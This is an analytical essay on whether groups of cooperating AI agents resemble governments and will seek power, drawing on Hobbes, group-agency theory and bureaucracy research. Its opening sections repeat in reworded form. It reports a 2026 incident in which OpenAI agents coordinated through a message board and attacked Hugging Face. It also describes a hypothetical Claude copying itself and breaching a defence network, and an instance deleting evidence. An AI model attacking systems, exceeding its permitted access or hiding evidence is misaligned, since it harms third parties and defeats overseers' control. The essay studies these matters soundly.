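# Governments and coordinated groups of AI agents: what the analogy shows about AI power-seeking

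## The comparison and the arguments built on it

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare AI systems with governments. A government knows more and can do more than any of the people in it, it outlives them, and an individual who opposes it usually loses. Many people expect the same of advanced AI. The comparison has become more common since companies began running large numbers of AI systems that can send one another messages, because a group of cooperating programs resembles a ministry or an army more than a single program does. Some people take the comparison as a reason to fear such groups, while others find it reassuring because people already live alongside governments.

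### Agents, groups and power

An *AI agent* is an AI system that works on a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. A program that looks up trains, compares fares, buys the ticket and enters the journey in a calendar is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers one question about trains is not.

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model, and a model can have many instances running at once. When two neighbours ask the same chatbot questions on the same evening, two instances answer. This makes counting agents harder than counting people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, describes agents that swarm and split faster than any human can track, and proposes a corporate form, the "A-corp", to connect them to humans the state can already identify.

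An *AI group* is a set of AI agents that communicate and adjust their actions to one another, whether or not anyone intended them to form a group. For example, if three colleagues each let an AI agent manage their diary, and the agents exchange messages to find an hour when everyone is free, the agents are an AI group for as long as the exchange lasts.

An *institution* is an organisation whose roles and rules survive changes of members. A village school, for example, replaces every teacher and pupil over forty years and remains the same school. A territory's *government* is the institutions that make and enforce binding rules for it, and together they form "the state".

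*Power* here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including against resistance. *Power-seeking* means acting to gain or keep power beyond what the assigned task or office permits, so a tax office can have enormous power over millions of people without seeking power. A tennis club treasurer who pays the bills is doing a job, but one who quietly becomes the only person able to sign cheques, so that the members are afraid to vote for anyone else, is seeking power.

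### From Hobbes to the "quasi-government"

The idea that a state is a kind of machine is much older than computers. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked why a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, should not count as having an artificial life. He then described the state as "an artificial man", larger and stronger than the natural man it protects. In his account, sovereignty is the state's soul, magistrates are its joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that make every joint do its duty. Counsellors are its memory, laws are its reason and will, sedition is its sickness, and civil war is its death.

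Unlike Hobbes, Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had thinking machines to compare the state with. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, he argued that corporations fit a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. They have goals, make plans and spend resources on carrying them out. Their knowledge is partly in files but mostly in the heads of their staff. He put "governments large and small" in the same genus, along with unions and churches. To show that a large corporation is a different agent from even its most powerful member, he pointed to Apple, which fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985.

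The Cambridge political scientist David Runciman gave the idea its fullest treatment in *The Handover* (2023). He describes states and corporations as robots that people began to build a few hundred years ago, with capacities far beyond any individual's and no natural lifespan. According to the review in Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, he likens the state to a general AI, which serves many functions, and the corporation to a narrow AI with a particular purpose. But Kirkus Reviews' *The Handover* quotes him as calling corporations and states "both like and unlike AIs".

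Meanwhile, people on internet forums about AI safety kept asking more bluntly how a government differs from the AI agent people fear, one that is smarter than any human, is hard to contain and may not share human values. One common answer was speed, since governments improve themselves slowly and unreliably, and new ones take a long time to arise.

By 2026 people were also making the comparison in the other direction, likening AI to nations. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls powerful AI a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

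## The comparison and the arguments built on it

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare AI systems with governments. A government knows more and can do more than any person in it, it outlives them, and an individual who gets in its way usually loses. Many people expect the same of advanced AI. The comparison has become more common since companies began running large numbers of AI systems that can message one another, because a group of cooperating programs resembles a ministry or an army more than a single program does. Some people take the comparison as a reason to fear such groups, while others find it reassuring because people already live with governments.

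### Agents, groups and power

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. For example, a program that looks up trains, compares fares, buys the ticket and enters the journey in a calendar is an agent, but a chatbot that answers one question about trains is not.

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model, and many instances of one model can run at once. If two neighbours question the same chatbot at the same moment, two instances answer. This makes agents harder to count than people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, describes agents that swarm and split faster than any human can track, and proposes a corporate form, the "A-corp", to connect them to humans the state can already identify.

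An *AI group* is a set of AI agents that communicate and adjust their actions to one another, whether or not anyone intended them to form a group. For example, three colleagues might each let an AI agent manage their diary. If the agents exchange messages to find an hour when all three colleagues are free, they are an AI group until the exchange ends.

An *institution* is an organisation whose roles and rules survive changes of members. A village school that replaces every teacher and pupil over forty years is still the same school. A territory's *government* consists of the institutions that make and enforce binding rules for it, and "the state" means those institutions as a whole.

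*Power* here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, even when others resist. *Power-seeking* means acting to gain or keep power beyond what the assigned task or office permits. A tax office can therefore have enormous power over millions of people without seeking any. A tennis club treasurer who pays the bills is doing a job, but would be seeking power by quietly becoming the only person able to sign cheques, so that the members dare not vote for anyone else.

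### From Hobbes to the "quasi-government"

The idea that a state is a kind of machine is much older than computers. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked why a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, should not count as having an artificial life. He then described the state as "an artificial man", larger and stronger than the natural man it protects. In his account, sovereignty is the soul, magistrates are the joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that make every joint do its duty. Counsellors are the memory, laws are the reason and will, sedition is sickness, and civil war is death.

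In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argued that corporations fit a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent (anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators). Corporations have goals, make plans and spend resources on carrying them out. Their knowledge is partly in files but mostly in the heads of their staff. He put "governments large and small" in the same genus, along with unions and churches. He also argued that a large corporation is a different agent from even its most powerful member, citing Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985.

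The Cambridge political scientist David Runciman wrote a book about the idea, *The Handover* (2023). He describes states and corporations as robots that people began to build a few hundred years ago, with capacities far beyond any individual's and no natural lifespan. According to the review in Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, he likens the state to a general AI, which serves many functions, and the corporation to a narrow AI, which has a particular purpose. Kirkus Reviews' *The Handover* quotes his description of corporations and states as "both like and unlike AIs".

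Meanwhile, people on internet forums about AI safety asked more bluntly how the feared agent, one that outthinks any human, resists containment and need not share human values, differs from a government. One answer was that governments improve themselves slowly and unreliably, and new ones take a long time to arise.

By 2026 the comparison also ran the other way, from AI to nations. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has called powerful AI "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he asked readers to suppose that such a country really did appear around 2027, with 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He wrote that it might be the most serious national security threat in a century, a line that Fortune (2026) put at the top of its report.

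METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 OpenAI agents that found a way to message one another in July, about 700 of which attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In August, Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack* described the agents as a "hierarchical quasi-government" and likened their message board to a parliament.

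Other observers have used different comparisons. The psychologist Michael Morris (2026) likens the agents to tribes in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) draw on Hobbes's account of the state of nature, the condition of people who have no government yet. They argue that agents that meet without shared norms or reliable enforcement are in a digital state of nature. In this comparison, AI agents resemble the population rather than a government.

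### How an argument from analogy works

A comparison becomes an argument when someone infers something from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the form of this inference. A known case resembles a new case in certain respects and has some further feature, so plausibly, though never with certainty, the new case has that feature or a similar one.

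In 1785, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued for life on other planets by comparing them to the Earth. Like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Earth supports life, so it is not unreasonable to think that they do too. Philosophers have disagreed about how good this argument is. Susan Stebbing found it fairly plausible because it claims so little. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so few of the relevant facts about the planets.

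A long list of similarities can also be worthless. In Peter Achinstein's example, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "has the same length as" does among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody would expect line segments of the same length to do so. To rule out such inferences, Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that the shared features must help cause the inferred feature in the known case, and that no essential part of that causal explanation be known to be missing from the new case.

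The encyclopedia judges Hesse's condition to be broadly right but a little too strict. For example, in 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted laboratory electricity. He had a strong pattern but no known cause, and he wrote "Let the experiment be made" because he saw the pattern as a reason to test the prediction.

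### The argument in premises

The warning about AI groups, laid out as a chain, runs like this:

1. Governments are group agents: they form judgements and aims as groups and act on them with some consistency.
2. The members of a government share information and protect one another.
3. Groups with these features gain power and keep it, because of these features.
4. AI groups have the same features.
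5. So AI groups will tend to seek power.

The word "because" in premise 3 meets Hesse's demand for a cause, and much of the argument depends on that causal claim. Governments and AI groups both produce vast amounts of text, but that similarity doesn't support any conclusion about power. Pooled information and mutual protection are better candidates for the cause, since they help a group get its way. But they explain only how a group could hold power, not why it would seek more.

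Several explanations of why governments seek power apply to AI groups to different degrees. Hobbes thought that rulers keep their weapons pointed at one another because no higher power protects them. If he was right, an AI group has the same motive only where it faces rivals and nothing restrains them all. Kuipers attributed the survival drive of corporate bodies to selection, since those that fail to guard their wealth disappear. He added that a robot may or may not have such a drive, because people design it. Writers on AI safety appeal to *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to want the same means, such as resources and survival. That would apply to any AI group with a long-term goal. If governments seek power only because ambitious people run them, the motive does not carry over to AI groups.

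Power-seeking means going beyond what the office permits. A government can also gain power lawfully, as when a parliament votes it a new tax or an electorate gives it a larger majority. The conclusion therefore follows only if premise 3 means that governments tend to overstep, which is a stronger claim than that they are powerful.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies meant to show that an idea deserves investigation from analogies meant to make it probable to some degree. Amodei's analogy of an imaginary country only has to show that the threat deserves investigation, since a security official can investigate a threat without thinking it likely. To support a forecast that AI groups *will* tend to seek power, an analogy has to make that outcome probable to some degree.

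### Warning, reassurance and change of subject

The five-step argument uses the comparison as a warning, but the comparison can also reassure. People have already handed a great deal of control to artificial agents such as states and corporations, and in Runciman's account these have made people richer, safer and healthier than earlier generations could have imagined. He also thinks they may yet prove destructive. Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, makes a related argument that the usual case for AI danger would also apply to corporations and would overstate how dangerous they are.

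The reassuring argument uses the same comparison but infers that people can live with AI groups, rather than that the groups will seek power. Hesse's question then becomes what made governments bearable. Runciman's answer, in the review that Slashdot carried, is a balance in which states and corporations hold each other in check and citizens enjoy both freedom and security. He calls these conditions the "narrow corridor", a term he borrows from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James A. Robinson. A gloomier answer from the forums is that democracies treat people well because contented, educated people produce more, so the restraint would vanish once machines did the work. On either account, the reassurance holds only if AI groups share the restraints on governments as well as their strengths. If slowness has kept governments tolerable, a fast-growing AI group gives more cause for alarm.

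A third group of writers uses the comparison to shift attention from AI to governments and corporations. Kuipers opened his paper by calling the risk of a robot takeover very small, then turned to corporations, which he described as artificial creatures that already own much of the world. He feared that they would subjugate people, and he compared the human future with that of the chicken and the dairy cow, which are in no danger of extinction. Forum writers have similarly asked why people who worry about AI do not spend as much effort on giant companies and nation-states. This argument requires only premises 1 to 3. Its conclusion is about governments and corporations, so someone can accept it and be no less worried about AI.

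### Where the objections strike

Some critics reject premise 1 by denying that governments are agents at all. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* holds that bureaucracies and markets have nothing that deserves to be called intention, although people have long talked about them, and about nations, as if they were intelligent beings with plans. The essay takes the same view of present-day AI, so the objection also applies to premise 4. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats the corporation as the standard example of collective, legal, non-human agency and places states in the same class. But the law ascribes this agency, and a group could have it without forming any aims of its own, so it does not settle whether governments have intentions.

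One can cite Hobbes himself against premise 2, because his artificial man could fall sick from sedition. Officials leak information, quarrel and rebel. Kuipers adds that the "organs" of a corporation check one another, so its members restrain the corporation as well as protect it.

An objection to premise 3 is that law, elections and rival institutions restrain many governments, and that governments lose power as well as gain it. Runciman describes exploitation and corruption as the way governments *fail*, which does not imply that all governments become exploitative and corrupt.

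Most of the recent criticism is directed at premise 4, the claim that AI groups have the same features. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues, in a discussion of legal personality for AI, that the analogy with corporations fails because corporate decisions ultimately trace back to human beings. The same is true of government decisions. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) points to a difference in *legitimacy*, meaning the right to rule or the belief of the ruled that the ruler has that right. Voters elect governments, whereas AI gains its standing when people delegate their judgement to it. Bariach and Law note that an agent may be dealing with another instance of its own model, whereas civil servants never work with copies of themselves.

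Other critics question the evidence that AI groups behave like institutions. Venkatesh Rao describes a dispute over the July events in which one side sees an early machine civilisation and the other sees an ordinary security failure, with poorly isolated software and exposed credentials. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects that the reasoning an AI model writes down may have little to do with how it reached its answer. If so, what an agent writes about helping "the collective" is not enough to show why it acted.

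Morris's tribes raise a different problem, which is that governments may not be the best case to compare AI groups with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a clearly better rival analogy can defeat an analogical argument. If AI groups are more like tribes, or a population without a state, than like a government, premises 1 to 3 could all be true and still be a poor guide to what AI groups will do.

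## When a group counts as an agent

The warning about AI groups starts from the premise that governments are group agents and then extends the comparison to groups of AI agents. Judging either step requires a way to tell a group agent from a group whose members merely cooperate or do the same thing at the same time. When a fire alarm goes off in a department store, the shoppers all head for the doors, but nobody would attribute beliefs or plans to the crowd.

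### Beliefs, aims and action

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for being an agent of any kind. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List gives the example of believing there is tea in the kitchen, wanting some, and going to get it.

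These conditions don't require a brain or consciousness, so a fairly simple machine can meet them. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes a robot that stands fallen bottles and glasses upright on a table. It has to detect which objects are lying down and adjust its grip and path to the size and position of each one. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but Pettit does not count it as an agent because it copes only with changes in the sun's angle. An agent has to keep pursuing its goal when circumstances change in larger ways.

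The same requirement rules out many groups of people who cooperate. In Pettit's example, strangers on a beach see a child in danger in the water and form a human chain to make a rescue that none of them could manage alone. They have a common goal and a plan. But we can't predict from the group's organisation what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been hiking and had found the child on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess from what we know about the individuals. A company, by contrast, has what Pettit calls "a plan, as it were, for making plans", meaning procedures for working out what to do in new situations, and these keep working when the staff change. List similarly holds that when workers go on strike, or villagers together provide something for the whole village, the agents are still the individuals.

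Pettit notes that a colony of ants or a hive of bees pursues goals much as a single animal does, though each insect contributes more or less mechanically. People, he argues, form a group agent only by acquiescing, which means knowingly doing what the organisation requires of them and accepting that others will do the same. Their acquiescence need not be voluntary. A worker who would starve without the job still helps to make up the company, and by the same reasoning a conscript helps to make up the army.

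### Three judges and a contract

A group's beliefs can differ from what most of its members believe. For example, "the court thinks the defendant is liable" doesn't always mean that most of the judges think so. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a problem in 1986 that shows why. *Paradoxes*, an online introduction to the theory of how groups combine their judgments, sets out their example.

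Three judges are deciding a breach-of-contract case. They must judge whether the contract forbade the defendant from doing a certain thing (*p*), whether the defendant did it (*q*), and whether the defendant is liable (*r*). Under the law, *r* is true if and only if *p* and *q* are both true.

| | Obligation (*p*) | Did it (*q*) | Liable (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
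| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. The general problem, which philosophers call the *discursive dilemma*, can arise wherever a group votes on several connected questions. For example, a town council that has to balance its budget may have majorities for a new swimming pool, for a freeze on local taxes and against cutting any other service.

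The court can restore consistency in two ways. If it votes on the premises and applies the law to the results, it finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable. If it votes only on the conclusion, it finds the defendant not liable, but this verdict contradicts the judges' majority views on the premises.

A group can even adopt a proposal that every member rejects. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells a case of Pettit's in which three employees consider giving up some pay for a common purpose. Each thinks the proposal fails a different criterion, so all three reject it. But on each criterion, the other two think it passes, so the group will adopt the proposal if it votes criterion by criterion.

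Suppose we change the court case so that Judges B and C reject both premises, while Judge A still answers yes to everything. The votes on liability are the same as before, with A for and B and C against, but a court that votes on the premises now finds the defendant not liable instead of liable. The court's judgment on *r* therefore can't be worked out from the judges' votes on *r* alone, by majority or any other rule, because it depends on their votes on the premises.

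This is the main sense in which a group can have views of its own. List accepts that the judges' votes and the procedure together still determine everything the court concludes, but he claims that one cannot work out the group's view on a question from the members' views on that question alone.

### The case against group minds

Many philosophers think this is too little to make a group an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* traces the dispute back to 1948, when Lewis argued that only individuals act and are responsible for what they do, and that talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for many individual acts. In 1979, Peter French argued against this kind of view, saying that a corporation's organisation chart and decision rules turn the acts of individuals into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez objected that actions always originate in the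 members. He argued that intentions literally reside in the conscious minds of individual people, and that a corporation has them only in an "as-if" sense.

Spiegel (2026) makes a recent version of the objection in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*. She draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how early humans learned to hunt together by adopting a common goal and dividing up the roles, and she thinks the same kind of coordination explains much larger groups. When people say that Russia is the aggressor in a war, on her account there are many individuals who have synchronised with one another in waging it, but no further entity called "Russia". Spiegel uses the same theory of aggregation as List and Pettit, so she does not dispute the arithmetic of the three judges, but she questions whether the result is the belief of anything.

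List's main argument that group agents are real is that social science can't do without them. Economists explain firms, and some scholars of international relations explain states, by treating them as rational actors with goals. A profit-maximising firm may even fit the economists' model of a self-interested agent better than any human does. List argues that if we have to treat something as an agent to best explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one, just as we believe in gravity because physics can't do without it.

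But a group's decisions may still be best explained by looking at its members. Moen (2023), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, argues that people vote strategically to gain control of their groups, and that we will miss this if we treat the groups as agents. Suppose the three judges vote on the premises, and Judge B, who thinks the defendant did nothing wrong, sees that the court will find the defendant liable. Judge B can prevent this by voting that the contract imposed no obligation, while privately believing that it did. The court then rules two to one that there was no obligation and finds the defendant not liable, even though two of its three judges believe there was one.

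Suppose a second case turns on the same clause, and this time everyone agrees that the defendant did what the clause forbids. Someone who treats the court as an agent with beliefs will expect it to find no obligation again. Someone who knows the judges will expect Judge B to vote sincerely and the court to find the defendant liable. The first prediction will be better if the court follows its own precedents, because its past findings then constrain the judges whatever they privately think. Otherwise, the second will be better. In another paper, Moen argues that where a group forms false beliefs, treating it as an agent doesn't help explain or predict what it does.

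To forecast what a group will do, it is useful to know how firmly its procedures and past commitments bind its members, and we can study this without deciding whether group minds exist. It also affects how people can respond to a dangerous group. Removing a few members may be enough if the danger comes from their manipulating the rules, but if it comes from the procedures, new members will carry on as before.

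### Ministries, courts and parties

List and Pettit both count states as group agents, yet the parts of a state often work against one another. For example, a trade minister may sign a treaty, parliament may refuse to ratify it, a court may strike down the law meant to implement it, and the opposition may promise to withdraw from the talks. List answers that disagreement among members doesn't count against a group's agency, as long as we still have to treat the group as an agent to explain its overall behaviour.

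A state can act as an agent largely because its constitution determines whose decision counts as the state's. A minister's signature, for example, may not commit the state until parliament votes. For Pettit, group agency requires members to accept the guidance of an authorised spokesperson, or of a voice they construct through agreed procedures. This enables the group to make and keep commitments. A treaty that parliament has ratified can bind a later government whose ministers campaigned against it.

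States meet the conditions to different degrees, and better in some matters than in others. Scholars often model the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. That model leaves out almost everything that happened inside each country, but it can still help explain how they dealt with each other. Treating a state as one agent helps much less in explaining a dispute between an interior ministry that wants to read citizens' letters and a court that forbids it. Saying that "the state" wants to read the letters would hide the dispute, so it makes more sense to treat the ministry and the court as separate agents. In a civil war, two bodies may each claim to speak for the state, with no procedure that both accept, and then there may be no single agent.

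The premise that governments are group agents is therefore reasonable for a government with settled procedures but weak for one that is falling apart. It also doesn't identify which agent is acting in a particular case. When a government oversteps its powers, the agent that wanted this may be a ministry, a party or a president, and the rest of the government may have opposed it.

### Social and electronic hardware

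List goes further than most writers who liken governments to machines, suggesting that group agents are a special case of AI systems, with social instead of electronic "hardware". Agency can arise from cells in animals and people, from circuits in robots, and from organised people in courts and companies. Like an AI system, a court takes in information from several sources, combines it and has to keep the resulting beliefs consistent.

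List notes that a company consists of people, whereas people only design, build and operate an AI system. A group of AI agents is more like a company in this respect, because it consists of agents, so the discursive dilemma applies to it too. Three AI agents that had read different documents could give the same answers as the three judges, and whoever set them up would have to choose between the same two procedures.

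Nothing in List and Pettit's conditions prevents a group of AI agents from being an agent itself. A company could build such a group by giving ten AI agents a common goal, a shared record of findings and a fixed rule for reaching decisions. It is harder to tell whether a group that nobody designed counts as an agent.

### Grinbaum's "Board"

The OpenAI agents that messaged one another in July 2026 were such a group, since their developers had intended them to work alone. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) asks what they had created. He distinguishes the message board, only a place to store text and files, from what he calls "the Board", the social order the agents built by using it.

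Grinbaum treats the Board as an entity for four reasons. It was *emergent*, since nobody set out to create it. It was *persistent*, because its conventions and projects outlasted the agents who began them. It was *internally differentiated*, with coordinators, recruiters and agents who owned particular resources. And it was *normatively effective*, because agents treated its directions as reasons to act. Some obeyed and others refused, but even those that hesitated took its demands into account. The Board therefore had *authority in fact*, whether or not it had any right to direct them.

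He calls this pattern "self-transcendence". The members of a group create an order among themselves, and each of them then experiences it as if it were a rule from outside. A queue, for example, exists only because people stand in it, yet each new arrival finds it already there and goes to the back.

Grinbaum does not claim, however, that the Board met all the conditions for being an agent. He describes it as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". Its membership kept changing and its boundaries were porous. It had no unified procedure for making decisions and no mechanism for holding it responsible as a whole. Its most visible coordinator was not the main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face.

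Pettit's beach example helps show why the missing procedure matters. The Board did better than the rescuers in one respect, because its projects survived the loss of the agents who had started them. But suppose half of its coordinators had wanted to attack a different company and the other half had wanted to stop. A cabinet can take a vote, and the losing ministers know they have lost. The Board had conventions for resolving some conflicts between agents, but no established way to decide what the group as a whole would do. To predict the outcome, one would have to know which agents wrote the most persuasive messages and how many others read them.

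Grinbaum argues that any explanation based on a single agent's task will be incomplete, because agents also responded to commitments, assignments and conventions that came from others. He is right, but this does not make the Board an agent. We can explain each agent's actions by referring to other agents' messages, without attributing an aim or belief to the Board as a whole. The Board could more easily qualify under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's looser test, which counts anything as an agent if treating it as one yields plenty of useful predictions. For List, successful prediction of this kind is only evidence that something meets the three conditions.

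Much of the Board's apparent unity may also come from how people describe it. Grinbaum compares press accounts of the agents with an ancient Jewish text, the *Book of the Watchers*, in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to carry out a forbidden plan together, because their leader fears that the others will back out and leave him to be punished alone. The agents' logs contain thousands of requests, replies and copied habits, but no single moment like the oath, when many angels became one party. Grinbaum calls it a "Hermon moment" when people retell a process like this as if it had a founding scene. He accepts that people need such stories to make sense of more than 70,000 messages and files. But readers who are told that the collective "wanted" or "decided" something may pay less attention to the people who designed and supervised the system.

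A group can do great harm without being an agent. In a bank run, depositors who each want only their own money back can ruin a bank that none of them wished to harm. So the finding that the Board did not qualify as an agent does not show that it was safe. The finding does weaken the comparison with governments, because a government has procedures that can turn its members' disagreements into one decision and hold the members to it.

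### One agent or many?

It is also unclear how many agents an AI group contains. In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein open with a story set in 2030, in which someone lets the AI model Claude fix a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a rival company's model and sends out a cluster of cheaper models. Three months later the FBI arrives because one or more of these systems has used a defence contractor's network. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein ask whether the Claudes are one agent, because they began as identical copies, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory.

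Counting models can give the wrong number of agents. If a buyer and a seller each use an instance of the same model to negotiate a price, the two instances run the same software but have opposite aims. They also have different information, since each receives only its own client's instructions. By List's conditions they are two agents, however similar they are in style and skill.

Counting instances can also give the wrong number of agents. One instance may work on a long project until it runs out of context space, write notes for its successor and stop. If the successor reads the notes and continues towards the same goal, it is natural to say that one agent did the whole project. A cluster of instances may also work together so closely towards a single goal that studying them separately adds nothing. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib therefore look for units with stable, coherent goals, whatever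 mixture of models and instances produces them, so that the law has something it can usefully hold liable.

In line with this approach, Rovane (2019) argues that the usual examples of human group agency are best seen as cases in which a group meets the condition for *individual* agency. Applied to AI, her view suggests that a tightly integrated set of instances may be one agent rather than a society of agents, much as a person is one agent made of many cells.

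Instances of one model might also become a group agent in a way that people cannot. Pettit thinks that human groups need acquiescence because people don't act for a group by reflex, as bees do for a hive. Copies of one model have the same trained dispositions, so they could conceivably act towards a common result without procedures or messages between them. The agents on the Board argued, hesitated and sometimes refused, which looks more like acquiescence than reflex. But Grinbaum, like Newport, warns against taking the agents' written reasons at face value.

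The warning about AI groups assumes that members protect one another, so it matters whether those members are separate agents. An official who hides a colleague's mistake takes a risk for someone else. But if two AI instances belong to one agent, an instance that deletes evidence of what the other did is more like a burglar wiping away his own fingerprints.

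## How institutions share information and protect their members

The warning about AI groups relies on the premise that members of a government share information and protect one another. Political scientists and sociologists studied both behaviors long before AI agents existed, and they found that governments do both inconsistently. A tax office can look up what someone earned nine years ago, but the minister in charge of it may find out long after others that its new computer system doesn't work.

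### Files, specialists and official secrets

*Bureaucracy*, written by the German sociologist Max Weber in the early twentieth century, is the classic account of how a bureaucracy comes to know so much. Each office has a fixed area of responsibility and is staffed by full-time, trained specialists. They record their work in files, and lower offices report to higher ones. When an official leaves, a successor inherits the files and the rules. An official deciding on a building permit can therefore draw on a surveyor's report about the soil, a fire officer's notes on the exits and a record of a flood in 1987. The people who wrote these may never have met, and none of them needs to know what the others knew.

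Weber thought the officials' disciplined habits mattered even more than the files. He expected everyone to go on following the familiar rules even if the files were destroyed, so he called it naive to hope, as followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin did, that destroying documents would end the officials' power. When Otto von Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised that the ministers he had dominated for years carried on without him.

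Expert knowledge gives officials power over the public and over the political masters they serve. Weber compared such a master, whether a king, a parliament or an electorate, to a dilettante facing an expert. Frederick the Great's angry decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia failed because his officials ignored them.

Officials can widen this gap by keeping what they know to themselves. Weber accepted that diplomats and generals need some secrecy, but he argued that bureaucracies hide far more than their work requires because secrecy shields them from criticism. He also argued that they prefer a badly informed parliament because it is powerless. *Weber* (Harper's, 2009), a commentary on this argument, applies it to Germany before and during the First World War. It argues that officials there mostly invoked secrecy to hide foolish, corrupt or even criminal conduct, and that this habit helped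 Germany lose the war.

Weber also linked secrecy to loyalty. *Official Secrets* (Healy, 2006) quotes his description of a party cabinet that protects itself by "monopolizing official secrets and maintaining solidarity against all outsiders". This is very close to the premise about governments, but Weber qualified the conclusion, saying that the party in control takes over all the powers of the state unless there is an effective separation of powers.

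### Whispering down the lane

Information also gets lost inside an institution, even when nobody is hiding it. The economist Gordon Tullock, who spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, compared a bureaucracy to the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. According to Econlib, he expected errors to grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain and also to increase with the complexity of the message.

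Oliver Williamson, another economist, turned this idea into a model in 1967, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out and extend. Let *a* be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out. In an organisation with *n* levels, an instruction changes hands *n* − 1 times, so the fraction that survives from top to bottom is

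*A* = *a*^(*n* − 1).

If each handover preserves 90% of what matters, six handovers preserve 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Reports passed up a hierarchy lose information in the same way. Williamson took his evidence from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had eighteen people redraw a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's sketch. The last drawing was recognisably a cat. This distortion didn't require a motive, and Williamson expected larger losses where subordinates have their own aims.

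Six handovers is few for a large government. Light (2017), in *People on People on People*, found that in 2002 nurses in US veterans' hospitals reported upwards through nine formal layers and air traffic controllers through twelve. If each layer passed on 90% of what it received, 39% of a nurse's message would reach the top, and 28% of a controller's.

The 90% is only an illustration, and in the model, nobody restores information lost at an earlier level. Real organisations can also add a second route. If a fact has a 53% chance of getting through one chain, two independent chains raise its chance to 78%, because both fail only 22% of the time. Weber gives an example from Persia, where telegraph officials had orders to report events in the provinces directly to the Shah, bypassing the local authorities.

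How much gets lost also depends on the kind of information. *Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare control over people's output with control over their behavior. Output control passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, but behavior control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. On this evidence, a police chief can more easily find out how many arrests a unit made than how its officers treated the people they arrested.

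Some information is lost because managers deliberately withhold it. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, examined about 10,000 assessments of proposed innovations at a consumer goods company and found cases where managers passed fewer ideas up in steeper hierarchies. One economic theory predicts the opposite, because middle managers in a taller hierarchy can rely on their superiors to catch mistakes. In the paper's laboratory study, people became much less willing to pass ideas up when they felt they had no control over the outcome, while fear of criticism had only a small effect.

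Other officials never gather the information. In *Hierarchy and Information* (2018), Rogger and Somani asked 1,831 Ethiopian officials in 382 organisations about basic facts such as the population of their district or the number of children in school. Forty-nine per cent gave answers that were off by at least half. On questions within the officials' own field, such as schooling for education officials, 62% did. Rogger and Somani point out that gathering information takes effort, that a superior may overrule the official who makes the effort, and that officials are tempted to leave the work to colleagues. Local officials knew more than those in the capital only where managers monitored their staff properly. Sending officials a written briefing reduced their errors, but only in organisations with below-average management.

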